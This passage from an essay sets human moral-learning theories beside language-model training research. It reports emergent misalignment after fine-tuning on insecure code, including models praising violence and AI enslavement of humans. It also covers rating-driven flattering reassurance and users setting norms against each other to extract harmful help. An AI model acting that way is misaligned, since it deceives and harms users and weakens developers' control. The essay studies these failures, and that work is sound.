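Other researchers have had less success with documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results from training a model on documents about misbehaving AIs. The model behaved worse in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little difference. The later training may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm, which could have strengthened what the documents taught, while training in reasoning need not do so.

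Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly." Anthropic has not solved this problem, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Training a neural network on one kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. None of the examples mentioned morality. Afterwards, when asked about things unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised violence or said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

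Nichols's size principle predicts the opposite. The examples fit both a narrow pattern, "write unsafe code," and a much wider one, "act maliciously." After 6,000 examples, a learner following the principle should be certain that the narrow pattern is correct. The network nevertheless partly learned the wide pattern.

A second experiment by Betley's group suggests why. It used the same flawed code, but the user asked for it in order to teach a security class. The model trained on these examples did not start giving malicious answers, so the malicious answers in the first experiment depended on what the code revealed about the assistant, and not only on the code. The model had already learned to predict malicious characters during pretraining, and strengthening one of them may take a smaller change to the weights than learning a single bad habit. Railton's students did something comparable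 when they judged a push partly by what kind of person could do it.

That explanation may also account for some of Anthropic's results. Training on advice that shows good character could strengthen a model's good character as a whole, while training on 10,000 refusals of temptations to misbehave might teach it only to refuse them. The explanation doesn't account for why Anthropic's other efforts to shape Claude's character so often had narrow effects.

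### What a network's training leaves out

Of the three signals that can teach a boy not to hit a playmate, a chatbot's ratings correspond mostly to praise and punishment. Through pretraining, the network can learn to predict that a child who is hit will cry, but only a lower rating, not the crying, counts against it. If a chatbot tells a user that a lump is nothing to worry about and the user rates the answer highly, reinforcement makes such reassurance more likely. The network receives no correction if the user turns out months later to have cancer.

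A chatbot therefore resembles Greene's prosecutor, who learns from juries what persuades them but not which verdicts are just. Raters can be more careful than juries, and developers can ask them to judge an answer by its likely effects. The network's training is then only as good as the raters' predictions of harm. Kutasov and colleagues ran into this problem when they chose training examples using the network that normally predicts people's ratings. The model trained on those examples did even worse than the one that misbehaved 15 percent of the time. They think the rating network was a poor guide to good behavior in such scenarios.

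People also live with the consequences of what they do. Someone who breaks a promise may lose a friend and remember it for years. A chatbot usually starts each conversation with the same weights, whatever happened in the last one. Some reinforcement learning uses real outcomes, such as whether a program runs, but few moral questions have an outcome that a computer can check. Mao's tall agent lived with consequences, but only because the researchers had decided in advance how much to penalize it for its partner's hunger.

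The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (2025) that current training gives language models shallow dispositions rather than a real ability to deliberate about norms. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. A user can exploit this by presenting a harmful request so that refusing it looks unhelpful. People also fall for such tactics, but Millière thinks deliberation makes them more resistant, because they can notice the conflict and ask which norm matters more. He thinks even models trained to reason at length still have this weakness.

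The advice experiment is some evidence that training can go deeper than this, since the model behaved better in situations unlike its training examples. But it doesn't answer Millière's argument, because the tests put a model in a tempting situation, whereas his is about users who deliberately set one norm against another. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they didn't anticipate.

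### What the networks can tell us about people

Theories of human moral learning also have implications for neural networks. If Greene is right that a good intuition requires representative training cases and good feedback, a model trained on conversations should be unreliable when it acts alone, as Claude 4 was. Nichols would expect the same, because a learner who sees good conduct only in conversations has no evidence that the rules apply elsewhere. When Kutasov's group added descriptions of software tools to some of the training conversations, the models improved faster on the tests, even though they never needed the tools. Railton, who emphasizes models of people over rules about acts, can explain Betley's results more easily than Nichols can.

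If a theory correctly predicts what a network does, that is only weak evidence that the theory is true of people. Many kinds of learner do badly outside their training, so Claude 4's failures don't favor Greene's theory over others that predict the same failures. A network and a child can also reach the same judgment in different ways.

Language models can discuss intention, harm and side effects fluently, although no programmer gave them the kind of moral grammar that Mikhail thinks children are born with. This shows that a learner can pick up these distinctions from human text without such a grammar. But these models learn from far more language than any child could hear, and much of it was written by adults who already made the distinctions, including philosophers explaining the trolley cases. To challenge Mikhail more directly, researchers would have to train a network on roughly what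 a three-year-old has seen and heard, and test whether it still distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect.

Results from networks can also suggest experiments with people. Kutasov's model behaved better after learning to give advice about other people's dilemmas than after learning from examples of resisting temptation. Researchers could ask some children to practice turning down chances to cheat at a game, and others to advise a friend who is tempted to cheat. Both groups would then play a different game in which cheating was easy. If the children who gave advice cheated less, that would be evidence, which experiments on networks can't provide, that putting values into words changes how people act.
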